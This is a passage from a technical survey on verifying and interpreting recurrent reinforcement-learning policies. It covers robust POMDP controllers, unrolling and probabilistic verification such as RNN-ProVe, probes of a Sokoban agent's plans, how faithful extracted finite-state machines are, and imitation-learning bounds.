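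### Planning for the worst case

A controller verified on one model may do worse in the real environment, as in the T-maze with a higher collision risk. A robust controller does as well as possible in the worst of several models.

In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) combined this idea with controllers extracted from recurrent networks. Their models give a range for each uncertain probability. In an aircraft problem, for example, the probability that a pilot responds lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Their method alternates between computing a controller for the current model and changing the model, within the ranges, to make that controller perform as badly as possible. It then trains the network further on the new model.

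The worst case can be computed exactly for a finite-state controller, which is why the method extracts one in every round. Suppose an action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent has to try again. The expected cost $x$ satisfies

$$x = 1 + (1-p)\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the cost lies between 1.25 and 1.67, and the robust value is 1.67. A larger problem has one such equation for each pair of environment state and memory node, and each equation uses whichever probabilities in the ranges give the highest cost. The result is an upper bound on the true cost, but it may be too high because the same uncertain probability can take different values in different memory nodes. To get a single model for further training, Galesloot and colleagues solve a linear program that chooses one fixed set of probabilities.

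Galesloot and colleagues compared their method with sequential convex programming, which optimises a controller whose size the user chooses beforehand. In the aircraft problem, their method's median cost was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for sequential convex programming with the better of two controller sizes. On the Intercept problem, however, sequential convex programming did better with a three-node controller. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that this is because of their teacher, which assumes that the agent will know the true state after one more step and so places little value on gathering information. Lexpop avoids this weakness because it has no teacher.

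### One controller for thousands of models

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* considers a finite list of models instead of ranges. All the models have the same states, actions and observations, but their transition probabilities and rewards can differ. One of them is the real environment, and it stays the same throughout a run. If $J_i$ is a controller's value in model $i$, its robust value is

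$$\min_i J_i.$$

In the paper's introductory example, an agent crosses a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. The agent observes only whether its current row contains an obstacle, and a wind sometimes blows it south. A two-node controller optimised for one of the three places hits the obstacle at least once on average in one of the other two models. The paper's algorithm, RFPG, finds a two-node controller that uses its memory to determine where the obstacle is. This controller's worst result across the three models corresponds to at most a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle once.

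Computing the controller's value on each model separately is feasible for three models but takes too long for thousands, so RFPG combines the models into one. If an action has the same effect from some state in many models, the combined model stores that effect only once. Where the models differ, an imaginary opponent chooses which version applies. If the opponent may choose again at every step, it can lower the controller's value at least as much as any single model in the group can. If the value against this opponent is higher than the worst value found so far, none of the models in the group can be the worst, and the search can skip them all. The program PAYNT, which SAYNT also uses, carries out the search.

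Once RFPG has found the worst model, it takes ten gradient steps, adjusting the controller's probabilities to improve its performance on that model, and then searches again. The robust value doesn't always rise, because improving the controller for one model can make it worse for another. RFPG therefore keeps the best controller it has found.

The robust version of Lexpop uses the same search but trains a network:

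1. Train the network with PPO on a collection of models, which at first contains a few chosen at random.
2. Extract a controller.
3. Use PAYNT to find the model in which this controller does worst.
4. Add that model to the collection and repeat until time runs out.

Most of the training uses recently added models. Each model gets 0.4 times as many of the 256 simulated environments as the one added after it. Once the collection is large, the newest model gets about 154 environments, the one before it 61 and the one before that 25. This helps the network deal with its latest weakness, but it may forget how to handle older ones.

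Both methods had one hour for each problem. Higher values are again better:

| Problem | States | Models | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
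| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

RFPG performed best on rover and obstacles-8-5, the two problems with the fewest states. It computes its gradient over all the states of a model, which is quick with 86 states but very slow with 262,000. On avoid, only the Alergia version's lead over RFPG was statistically significant, and RFPG had the best single run of the three methods.

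On drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles, where the differences are huge, RFPG couldn't complete even one round with its usual controllers. Hudák and colleagues therefore reduced the controllers to a single node, which left them without memory. The results show that RFPG can't handle such large problems within an hour, but not how good its controllers would be with more time.

The surrogate also did much better than Alergia on moving_obstacles. Hudák and colleagues keep training the same surrogate across rounds, whereas Alergia starts from scratch each round and gave less stable results.

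When Hudák and colleagues added random models on drone-2-6-1 instead of searching for the worst case, training became unstable and the controllers' robust values were far lower with either extraction method. This makes sense, because twenty models drawn at random from 3,200 have less than a 1% chance of including any particular one.

### Where the memory runs out

The robust controllers fell further behind their networks than the controllers for single models did. On avoid-large, the gap grew as the network improved. The surrogate might have imitated the network poorly, or its memory might have been too small. The agent in this problem has only 11 observations for 45,000 states, or about 4,000 states per observation on average. It also has to infer from the history which of the 7,056 models it is in.

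Hudák and colleagues tested this by removing the discrete layer from the surrogate, so its memory could take any real values. On the models used for training, the modified surrogate performed about as well as the original network. They conclude that the drop in performance comes from limiting the memory, not from imitating the original network.

The experiment rules out a general failure to imitate, since the same kind of network succeeded with continuous memory. However, removing the layer both lifts the limit of ten nodes and eliminates the random, blended choices that make a discrete memory harder to train. Surrogates with 20, 50 and 100 nodes would help separate these effects. If their values approached the network's, ten nodes were too few; otherwise, the difficulty of training a discrete memory would be the more likely cause.

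With only 11 observations, even a hundred nodes would give a table of 1,100 entries, far fewer than the three-node controller for evade-n17 can have. Verification would be affected more, because the number of pairs of environment state and memory node would rise from at most 450,000 to 4.5 million, and the search for the worst of 7,056 models would have to handle them in every round.

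## Working on the network itself instead of a machine

Verifying a controller extracted from a network doesn't guarantee anything about the network itself, which is a problem for someone who has to deploy the network. Some researchers therefore verify recurrent policies directly, and others study what a policy's memory holds without turning it into a list of states.

### Unrolling the network

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, verify policies over a fixed number of steps by unrolling them. To unroll a network for eight steps, they make eight copies of it and feed each copy's memory into the next. This gives a network without memory that produces the same output as the original for any eight observations. They then write the unrolled policy, the environment and the failure they want to rule out as linear constraints,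 some with yes-or-no variables. Any solution describes a run in which the policy fails, so if a solver proves that there is no solution, the policy can't fail within those eight steps.

They tried this on a policy with 16 memory values that had to keep a pendulum upright. In one failure the solver found, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the policy pushes it left until it tips past the limit after three steps.

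The answers are exact for the modelled environment, but verification time rises steeply with the number of steps. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unrolling a network with $n$ memory values for $t$ steps adds $(t-1)\,n$ nodes, and verification becomes exponentially harder as a network grows. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, ran the unrolling tool on a Lunar Lander policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units. Checking one step took about 23 seconds, checking five took more than two hours, and checking six exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds. Their own method checked ten steps in seven to nine minutes, but a landing takes far more than ten steps.

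Hosseini and colleagues also proved that some properties hold for unlimited time. They look for a set of pairs, each combining an environment state with a hidden state, that contains every possible starting pair and that no step leaves. If every pair in the set is safe, the policy is safe forever. They used this method to prove that a CartPole policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, and each check took at most 12 seconds. The proof covers the network itself, but it uses a simplified, piecewise-linear version of the physics. No algorithm can settle every question of this kind, and some of their checks on a policy with a single layer of 32 units ran out of time.

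### Memories that no history produces

A faster approach computes only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and one memory value $z$ that starts at 0. At each step, the network computes

$$y_1=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\qquad y_2=x_1+x_2,\qquad z'=\max(0,\,y_1-y_2+z).$$

$z$ always stays at 0, because $y_1$ can be 1 only when $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ is 0, and then $y_2$ is also 1. The method misses this because it stores each range separately. From $y_1$ between 0 and 1 and $y_2$ between 0 and 2, it computes that $y_1-y_2$ can be as high as 1, so its upper bound on $z$ rises to 1, then 2, then 3.

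Bounds can also include memories that the agent never forms. Suppose a T-maze policy stores a left cue as the hidden state (1, 0) and a right cue as (0, 1). Each value ranges from 0 to 1, so the bounds also allow (1, 1), which would mean that the agent saw both cues. If the network turned the wrong way from (1, 1), a method based on bounds couldn't rule out a failure, even though no history leads to that state. Bounds can still prove that a policy is safe, but if they don't, the policy may be safe anyway.

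### Estimating the share of bad memories

Marzari and Marchesini designed RNN-ProVe, which they present in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, to leave out such impossible memories. The user picks an environment state $s$ and an undesired action, such as driving into the obstacle ahead. Let $H_s$ be the set of feasible hidden states, meaning those that the policy could have when it arrives in $s$. RNN-ProVe estimates

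$$\frac{\text{volume of the part of } H_s \text{ that leads to the undesired action}}{\text{volume of } H_s}.$$

The paper proves that an exact calculation is #P-hard even for a single decision, before any time passes, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The proof treats the hidden state as the network's input. Earlier work showed how to build, for any formula, a network whose output is positive exactly where the input represents a solution. Measuring the volume of those inputs would give the number of solutions, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute that.

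RNN-ProVe therefore samples:

1. While the policy trains, record its hidden states together with the environment states in which they occur.
2. Train a classifier to judge whether a given hidden state is feasible in a given environment state.
3. For the chosen state, draw random hidden states from the full range and keep the ones that the classifier accepts.
4. Feed each accepted hidden state and the current observation into the network, and count how often it chooses the undesired action.

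The margin of error has three parts: the classifier's measured error rate $\hat e$, the uncertainty about that rate, and the uncertainty from sampling in step 4. To keep the sampling part below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the method needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

accepted hidden states. Suppose the user wants a total margin of 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time. That leaves 2 points for each of the other two parts, with $\delta=0.0005$ for each. The formula gives 10,368 accepted hidden states, and testing the classifier requires as many examples again.

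### What the experiments support

Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies for each task. In the navigation tasks, an agent crosses a grid seeing only the cells next to it, and the undesired action is one that leads to a collision. In the box-pushing tasks, two agents must push a large box together, and the undesired behaviour is failing to push when in position. The table gives the results for a million random hidden states, with 99% confidence. The exact method also uses the classifier but calculates the volume instead of sampling.

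| Task | Memory values | Exact method | RNN-ProVe | Without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43%, 216 s | 1.42% ± 1.0, 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01%, 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05, 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | over 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61, 0.02 s | 4.94% |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | 1.18% ± 1.76, 0.02 s | – |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | 1.73% ± 2.12, 0.05 s | – |

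The last column shows that without the classifier to exclude infeasible hidden states, the policy would look about 17 times worse on the smallest grid. On the 8 × 8 grid, the bad decisions were concentrated near obstacles, and average reward hadn't revealed them.

Only the 13% on the 8 × 8 grid is well above its margin of error. The results for the three largest tasks are compatible with no bad decisions, though the 16 × 16 result is also compatible with a share of 3.4%. The close match with the exact method shows that the sampling works, but both methods rely on the same classifier. Marzari and Marchesini checked the classifier separately only on the 4 × 4 grid, where an exact test of feasibility gave 1.44%.

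The margins may also be too narrow. The paper's theorem concerns bad hidden states as a share of *all* hidden states, but the table reports them as a share of those the classifier accepted, and it accepted only about one in eight in the navigation tasks. Wrongly accepted states make up a larger share of this smaller group. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of its tests. If it wrongly accepted that share of the million random hidden states, they would make up about 16,000 of the 127,000 it kept, or 13%. This worst case is five times the stated margin.

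The reported share of volume depends on how much space the classifier includes around the recorded hidden states. These grids have finitely many observations and actions, so the possible histories can only produce separate points in the space of hidden states, and points have no volume. With twelve memory values, a classifier that accepts one in eight random hidden states includes as much volume as a box covering 84% of each value's range, which seems generous for an agent in a known grid cell. Volume also doesn't measure how often the policy reaches each hidden state, so a share of 13% doesn't mean that the agent makes a bad choice on 13% of its visits.

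### Does extraction fail on large memories?

Marzari and Marchesini object that the extraction method of Carr and colleagues scales exponentially with the size of the hidden state and so works only for small networks. The number of possible codes does grow exponentially, and 64 three-valued units allow about $3\times10^{30}$. But a machine needs states only for codes that occur, and the Pong policies of Koul and colleagues used fewer than 400 codes with either 64 or 128 units.

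The number of codes that occur isn't always small, since the underwater platform policy used almost 17,000 in 400 episodes. It depends on how many different memories the policy uses and how finely the code divides them, not on how many numbers each memory contains. Hudák and colleagues, who set the number of nodes in advance, obtained good three-node controllers from networks with 32 memory values, the same number as in the largest network in the RNN-ProVe experiments. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks with a hidden size of 100.

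The objection does apply to the early grid method. Fixing the number of nodes also lowers the value of a policy that needs more memory than those nodes provide, as probably happened with the robust controllers for avoid-large. The user can at least detect this loss through model checking.

RNN-ProVe has its own difficulty with large memories. If feasible hidden states fill a shrinking share of the space as the number of memory values grows, nearly all random samples will be useless. In the published experiments, enough samples passed the classifier, but no network had more than 32 memory values.

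### Which guarantee for which purpose

The methods answer different questions:

| | Extraction with model checking | Unrolling | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | the controller | the network | the network |
| Result | exact probability of success over a whole run | whether any run of a few steps can fail | estimated share of hidden states that lead to a bad next action |
| Requires | a model with all probabilities | a model made of linear pieces | a simulator that shows the true state |

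In the T-maze with collisions, model checking shows that the two-node controller succeeds with probability 0.90. For a GRU policy in the same maze, RNN-ProVe could estimate how many of the feasible hidden states at the junction after a left cue lead to a right turn. It couldn't estimate how often the agent reaches the junction or how often it succeeds overall. If the engineer can choose what to deploy and has a good model, the controller's guarantee is more useful, because it is exact and covers the whole task.

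If the engineer has to deploy the network, ordinary simulation is a strong alternative to RNN-ProVe. By the same formula, about 9,500 complete runs are enough to estimate the network's success rate to within 2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. Simulation needs no classifier and weights each history by how often it occurs. RNN-ProVe is more useful for finding hidden states that are feasible but rare in normal runs, such as those after an unusual detour.

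*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports that most existing tools check one decision of a network without memory. When they handle recurrent networks, they typically check whether small changes to the inputs over a fixed number of steps can change the output. The survey argues that verification should instead consider the hidden states that real histories can produce, and accept probabilistic guarantees where exact analysis is infeasible.

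RNN-ProVe takes this approach, and Marzari and Marchesini are two of the survey's three authors, so the survey isn't independent support for it. The survey also classifies the guarantee of Carr and colleagues as "probabilistic". Their result is a probability, but the model checker calculates it exactly, whereas RNN-ProVe's estimate has a margin of error and can be off by more than that. The survey's section on recurrent policies doesn't discuss the work of Hosseini and colleagues, who had already proved properties of recurrent networks for unlimited time.

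### Plans in the memory of a Sokoban player

Studies of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban show that researchers can also interpret a recurrent policy's memory without extracting a machine. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, so it doesn't need memory to track hidden facts, but it can use memory to plan.

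*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 memory values for every square and updates them three times before each move. The researchers guessed that the network might store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact can be one of four directions or "never".

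They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. A probe given only the 32 values for a square predicted both facts far better than a probe given the board itself. The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, so the network was apparently still improving its plan during the wait.

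A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's memory. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction pattern that pointed along the long route. With these changes in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when the choice concerned its own path, and in 80.6% when it concerned a box's path. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

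Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the network's stored direction for a box made the box move in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box stuck. Changing the stored direction for the agent itself worked only 7.1% of the time.

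Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some changes fail because they alter one square while the rest of the memory still holds the old plan. Bush and colleagues changed every square on the short route, which may be why they succeeded more often. Together, the results are good evidence that the network acts on a stored plan for the boxes, but weaker evidence that it stores a separate plan for the agent's own steps.

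The two studies disagree about how the network finds its plan. Bush and colleagues saw routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and compared this to a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this result. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these walks. Such a walk would appear in an extracted machine as a chain of states, with no indication that the agent was using the time to plan.

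### Why a list of states would be too long

An extracted machine has one state for each complete memory, so it is a poor way to describe a memory with many independent parts. Suppose a T-maze has ten junctions in a row, and the agent sees one cue for each at the start. Before the first junction, a finite-state controller needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ nodes. Minimisation can't merge any of them, because histories that differ in any cue require different turns at that cue's junction. Describing the parts separately takes only ten bits and the rule that each bit stores one cue.

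A machine needs $k^m$ states to represent $m$ independent parts with $k$ possible values each, but a list of the parts and their values has only $m\times k$ entries. If each of four Sokoban boxes has ten possible routes, a machine needs up to 10,000 states to remember the complete plan, while a description by parts lists 40 routes. If the parts are the arrows on the 64 squares, with five possible values each, there are $5^{64}$, or about $5\times10^{44}$, combinations. Most of these aren't sensible plans, but even a tiny fraction of them would be far too many to list. The probe that reads the arrows needs only 160 numbers, because it applies the same five sets of 32 weights to every square.

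The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so a controller whose actions also depend on the observation could avoid storing the plan. In principle, it could play optimally with one node. But its table would then need an entry for every board, and even a single level without inner walls allows about 38 million arrangements of the boxes and the agent. The complexity would move from the nodes to the observations, as it did in the controller for evade-n17.

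Memory with many parts may also explain why Danesh and colleagues couldn't extract a useful machine from Atari games with random variation. If a policy stores several facts independently, each may recur often while their exact combination almost never does. The recordings would then produce separate paths that hardly meet, as they found. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could train probes for individual facts, such as the ball's direction, and check whether these recur across games when the complete codes don't.

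Describing a network by its parts also has drawbacks. Researchers have to guess the parts before they can look for them. This was easier for the Sokoban network because its memory has the same layout as the board, unlike the 32 memory values of an ordinary GRU. The probes also show what the memory contains at one moment but not how it changes from step to step, so researchers can't run them as a policy or pass them to a model checker. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) starts to explain these changes for Sokoban. It identifies parts of the hidden state that store future moves directly, which makes probes unnecessary, and analyses the network's weights to show how plans grow.

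Several small machines running side by side could combine some advantages of both approaches. In the maze with ten cues, ten two-state machines could replace the single machine with 1,024 nodes, and each would be easy to read. This works well only if the parts don't affect each other. In Sokoban, one box can block another's route, so a machine for one box would have to respond to the states of the others.

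## What the extracted machines keep and what they lose

An extracted machine can behave like its network in four senses:

- Action agreement: the machine chooses the network's action at all or nearly all steps of the recorded histories.
- Similar value: the machine earns about the same reward in the environment, or reaches the goal about as often.
- Reachable equivalence: the machine chooses the network's action after every history that the network can produce in its environment.
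- Full equivalence: the machine gives the network's output for every sequence of inputs, including sequences that the environment never produces.

Full equivalence implies reachable equivalence, and reachable equivalence implies equal value. If the machine and the network choose the same action after the first observation, they face the same probabilities for the second, and so on through the run. They therefore produce each history with the same probability. If the policy is random, the action probabilities have to match. Action agreement and similar value don't imply each other. The two Bowling machines that Koul and colleagues extracted follow different lists of actions, yet both score 60.

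In the T-maze, a deterministic policy that walks to the junction can produce only two complete histories, one for each cue, so two runs of the network are enough to check reachable equivalence. Full equivalence would also cover histories that never occur, such as one with a second cue halfway down the corridor. If a move can fail and leave the agent where it is, the number of possible histories has no limit, and no finite set of test runs covers them all. Reachable equivalence also depends on the environment. For example, the machine that swaps its two corridor states at every cell turns correctly after ten moves but wrongly after eleven.

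| Machines | Evidence | Closest match shown with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Automata for ten-state languages (Weiss and colleagues) | most agree with the network on at least 99.8% of random strings | action agreement |
| Tomita grammars, 16 code units (Koul and colleagues) | six of seven equal the known automaton; 100 test strings | action agreement |
| Mode Counter (Koul and colleagues) | full score and the known smallest size in eleven of twelve settings | similar value |
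| Deterministic Atari games | the machine repeats the recorded game of the network with bottlenecks | reachable equivalence, for a single history |
| Lunar Lander (Danesh and colleagues) | minimised machines score 15 and 58 points below the originals | similar value at best |
| Underwater platform (Lu and Liu) | reward 12% lower with bottlenecks; nobody ran the six-state machine | similar value, before simplification |
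| Mazes and grids (Carr and colleagues) | exact value of the controller, no value for the network | none |
| Planning problems (Hudák and colleagues) | exact value of the controller close to the network's simulated value | similar value |

None of these cases shows full equivalence between a machine and a network with continuous memory. Six of the Tomita machines match their *languages* on every string, but the test strings cover only a small part of what the networks might do. The Atari machines reach a higher grade than the Lunar Lander machines only because a deterministic game has a single history to reproduce.

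Full equivalence is easier to get when the network's memory is already finite. The controllers of Hudák and colleagues list what the surrogate network does for every combination of node and observation, so each controller is fully equivalent to a surrogate that picks one definite node at every step. But the surrogate only imitates the original network, and it learned from recordings of an altered policy. Hudák and colleagues removed unavailable actions before recording, which slightly affected the policy's performance but made extraction more stable. They also simulated the finished controllers and got values close to the exact ones, which makes the simulated values of the networks more credible.

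### High agreement without the cue

A run through the T-maze consists of ten moves forward and one turn. A one-node machine that always turns left at the junction matches a perfect network on all ten forward moves, and its turn is correct for one of the two cues. On average it agrees with the network on 10.5 of 11 actions, or 95.5%, but it fails in half of all episodes.

A machine can also store the cue and then lose it. Suppose a two-node controller ends up in the wrong node with probability 0.02 at each memory update, whether by storing the cue wrongly or by switching nodes in the corridor. It makes ten updates before the turn, one at the cue and nine in the corridor. Let $c_k$ be the probability that it is in the right node after $k$ updates, with $c_0=1$. A second error cancels the first, so

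$$c_k = 0.98\,c_{k-1} + 0.02\,(1-c_{k-1}), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c_{10}=\tfrac12\,(1+0.96^{10})\approx 0.83.$$

The controller turns the right way 83% of the time and agrees with the network on $(10+0.83)/11$, or 98.5%, of its actions. In a longer corridor, agreement goes up while success goes down:

| Moves before the turn | Action agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 83% |
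| 30 | 98.9% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 51% |

To succeed in 99% of episodes, the controller could make an error in only about one in 1,000 updates if each episode has ten moves, and one in 10,000 if each has a hundred.

Agreement misleads here because it gives every step the same weight, and most steps don't depend on memory. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses an imitation method that weights each situation by the gap between the expert's value and the value of the worst action. In the T-maze, if a wrong move in the corridor only delays the agent, the turn is the only step with any weight. Weighted agreement is then 50% for the one-node machine and 83% for the forgetful one, the same as their success rates. The method needs an estimate of each action's value, which networks trained with PPO, such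 as those of Hudák and colleagues, don't provide. With a model of the environment, computing the machine's value directly is simpler.

The Breakout network that never learned to press the fire button had the same problem.

### What the imitation bounds say

One might hope that enough agreement at least guarantees a similar value. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps $T$. In its usual form, it assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the copy differs from the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$ on the histories the *expert* produces. The copy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

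$$T^2\varepsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the copy stays on histories that the expert could have produced, so the chance that it makes any mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, it may reach situations that the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at each remaining step, for a total of at most $T$.

If a wrong turn in the T-maze costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the bound for $T=11$ is 5.5 for the one-node machine and about 1.8 for the forgetful one. Both are uninformative because no run can cost more than 1. With that maximum, the same argument gives the tighter bound $T\varepsilon$, which equals each machine's failure rate: 0.5 for the one-node machine and 0.17 for the forgetful one.

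Even the tighter bound helps little in long tasks. In a 600-step run, $T\varepsilon$ is below 1 only if agreement exceeds 99.83%.

*A reduction from apprenticeship learning to classification* (Schapire, 2010) gives a different form of bound, in which the loss in value is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The T-maze shows that this constant must depend on the length of the task if late rewards count as much as early ones, because as the corridor gets longer, the one-node machine's $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards 0 but the machine still fails half the time.

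For other tasks the bounds are far too pessimistic. A CartPole machine that pushes the wrong way once can usually correct the error at the next step, but the bound also covers the case where it never recovers.

One remedy is to collect examples from the copy's own runs. The algorithms that Ross and Bagnell propose move gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one over several rounds of training. Kohler and colleagues compared training on the expert's runs alone with DAgger, a method that runs the copy and records what the expert would have done in each situation. DAgger gave better copies in both groups of tasks where they compared the two. An extraction method could run the machine, feed the resulting observations to the network and record the network's choices. This would show what the network does after the machine's mistakes, but more examples can't add a node to a one-node machine.

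### When finite memory is enough

*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses a small problem to show how much memory an optimal policy needs. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door without the tiger, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening correctly indicates which door the tiger is behind with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

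The agent's belief depends only on the lead $k$, the number of times it has heard the tiger on the left minus the number of times on the right:

$$P(\text{tiger on the left}) = \frac{1}{1+(0.15/0.85)^k}.$$

Every lead gives a different probability, so an agent that kept listening could have infinitely many different beliefs. It doesn't need to distinguish them all. The table shows what happens if the agent always waits for a certain lead on either side and then opens the other door:

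| Lead | Chance that the agent is right | Expected reward for opening | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 0.98 |

Waiting for a lead of three makes each opening safer, but the extra listening isn't worth the time. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policy when later rewards are discounted, and it also opens at a lead of two. A Moore machine can implement this policy with five states: three for listening, at leads of −1, 0 and 1, and one for opening each door.

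If listening is only 65% accurate, the optimal policy waits for a lead of five, which takes eleven states by the same count. The problem still has two hidden states, three actions and two observations. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that there is no known limit on the optimal controller's size in terms of the problem's size. So someone who fixes the number of nodes before extraction, as Hudák and colleagues do with their surrogates, can't determine the right number from the model.

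A machine with too few nodes can perform badly. With one listening node and one node for each door, it can act only on the last sound. If sounds are 85% accurate and it opens a door after every one, it loses 3.75 per step on average, while an agent that listened forever would lose 1. Adding two more listening nodes turns the loss into a gain. Having too few nodes probably also limited the robust controllers for avoid-large.

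For some problems, no finite number of states is enough. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that even problems with two hidden states can require unlimited counting. Suppose the tiger problem is changed so that the agent hears one sound at every step without penalty, but can open a door only when a bell rings at a random time. The best choice is to open the door on the side where it has heard the tiger less often. The difference between the two counts can grow to any size before the bell rings. A finite machine has to treat some of these differences as the same, so after some sequences of sounds it opens the door more likely to hide the tiger.

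Such sequences may be very rare. For example, a controller might count only up to a lead of two on either side, ignore anything beyond that, and guess when the count is zero. If the bell rings after a long wait and the sounds are 85% accurate, this controller opens the tiger's door about 1.8% of the time. The optimal policy counts without limit, which requires infinite memory, and almost never opens that door. A controller that counts to five needs only eleven memory nodes and is nearly as good, opening the wrong door about 0.01% of the time.

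This holds more generally if the agent discounts later rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a plan for a large enough finite number of steps can come arbitrarily close to the optimal value, and such a plan has to distinguish only finitely many histories. There may be far too many to list, since a hundred steps with two possible observations each allow $2^{100}$ observation sequences. In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) instead search for the best controller of a given size. They call this problem intractable too, although it becomes much easier if the environment or the controller has a restricted structure.

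A finite-state machine can't count without limit, and by Casey's theorem, neither can a network with a noisy memory. Extraction from such a network therefore replaces a large finite memory with a smaller one. The loss matters only if the policy's value depends on the distinctions between memory states that were dropped.

### What makes a machine readable

The literature often treats a small number of states as a sign that people can understand a machine. Danesh and colleagues give some evidence against this, because they tried to interpret both large and small versions of the same policies. The table uses their results for the smaller code size:

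| Machine | States | Cells in the table | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, minimised | 3 | 33 | no clear description |
| Acrobot, pruned | 4 | 12 | swings back and forth to gain momentum |
| Boxing, minimised | 19 | 2,071 | tangled and very hard to decode |
| Boxing, not minimised | 1,274 | 1.6 million | a straight path |

Ranking the machines by number of states gives the wrong order in both games. Table size gives the right order for Acrobot and also explains why nobody could read the three-node controller, which has up to 474,000 entries. But it fails for Boxing, where nearly all of the 1.6 million cells are blank and the machine is just a long list of actions.

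Neither number measures whether the states mean anything. A state that covers situations as different as the four in the minimised Ms. Pac-Man machine is hard to name.

The two T-maze machines that fit the same recordings show the difference more clearly. In the first, state B means "the cue was right". In the second, which swaps states at every cell, B means "the cue was right and the agent has passed an even number of corridor cells, or the cue was left and the number is odd". The machines have the same number of states and equally large tables, but only the first has states that a person can easily describe. A useful test of whether a state has meaning is to look for a short statement about the history that is true exactly when the machine is in that state. A machine that passes this test may still be unfaithful to the network, which might have learned the awkward rule.

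Danesh and colleagues intended their method for reinforcement learning researchers and advanced practitioners, but they judged readability themselves and didn't test whether anyone else understood the machines. Hudák and colleagues call their surrogate "self-interpretable", but they measured its value and size and report no test with people. Koul and colleagues, Lu and Liu, and Carr and colleagues likewise published only scores, sizes, values and their own interpretations. User tests of extracted machines may exist elsewhere, but these studies provide no evidence from such tests that their machines help people understand a policy.

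### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part and what they have to do. Kohler and colleagues therefore propose two measurements that need no participants. Both stand in for simulatability, which is how easily a person could work out a policy's actions by hand:

- The time a computer takes to choose one action stands for the effort of working out one action.
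- The size of the policy in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it.

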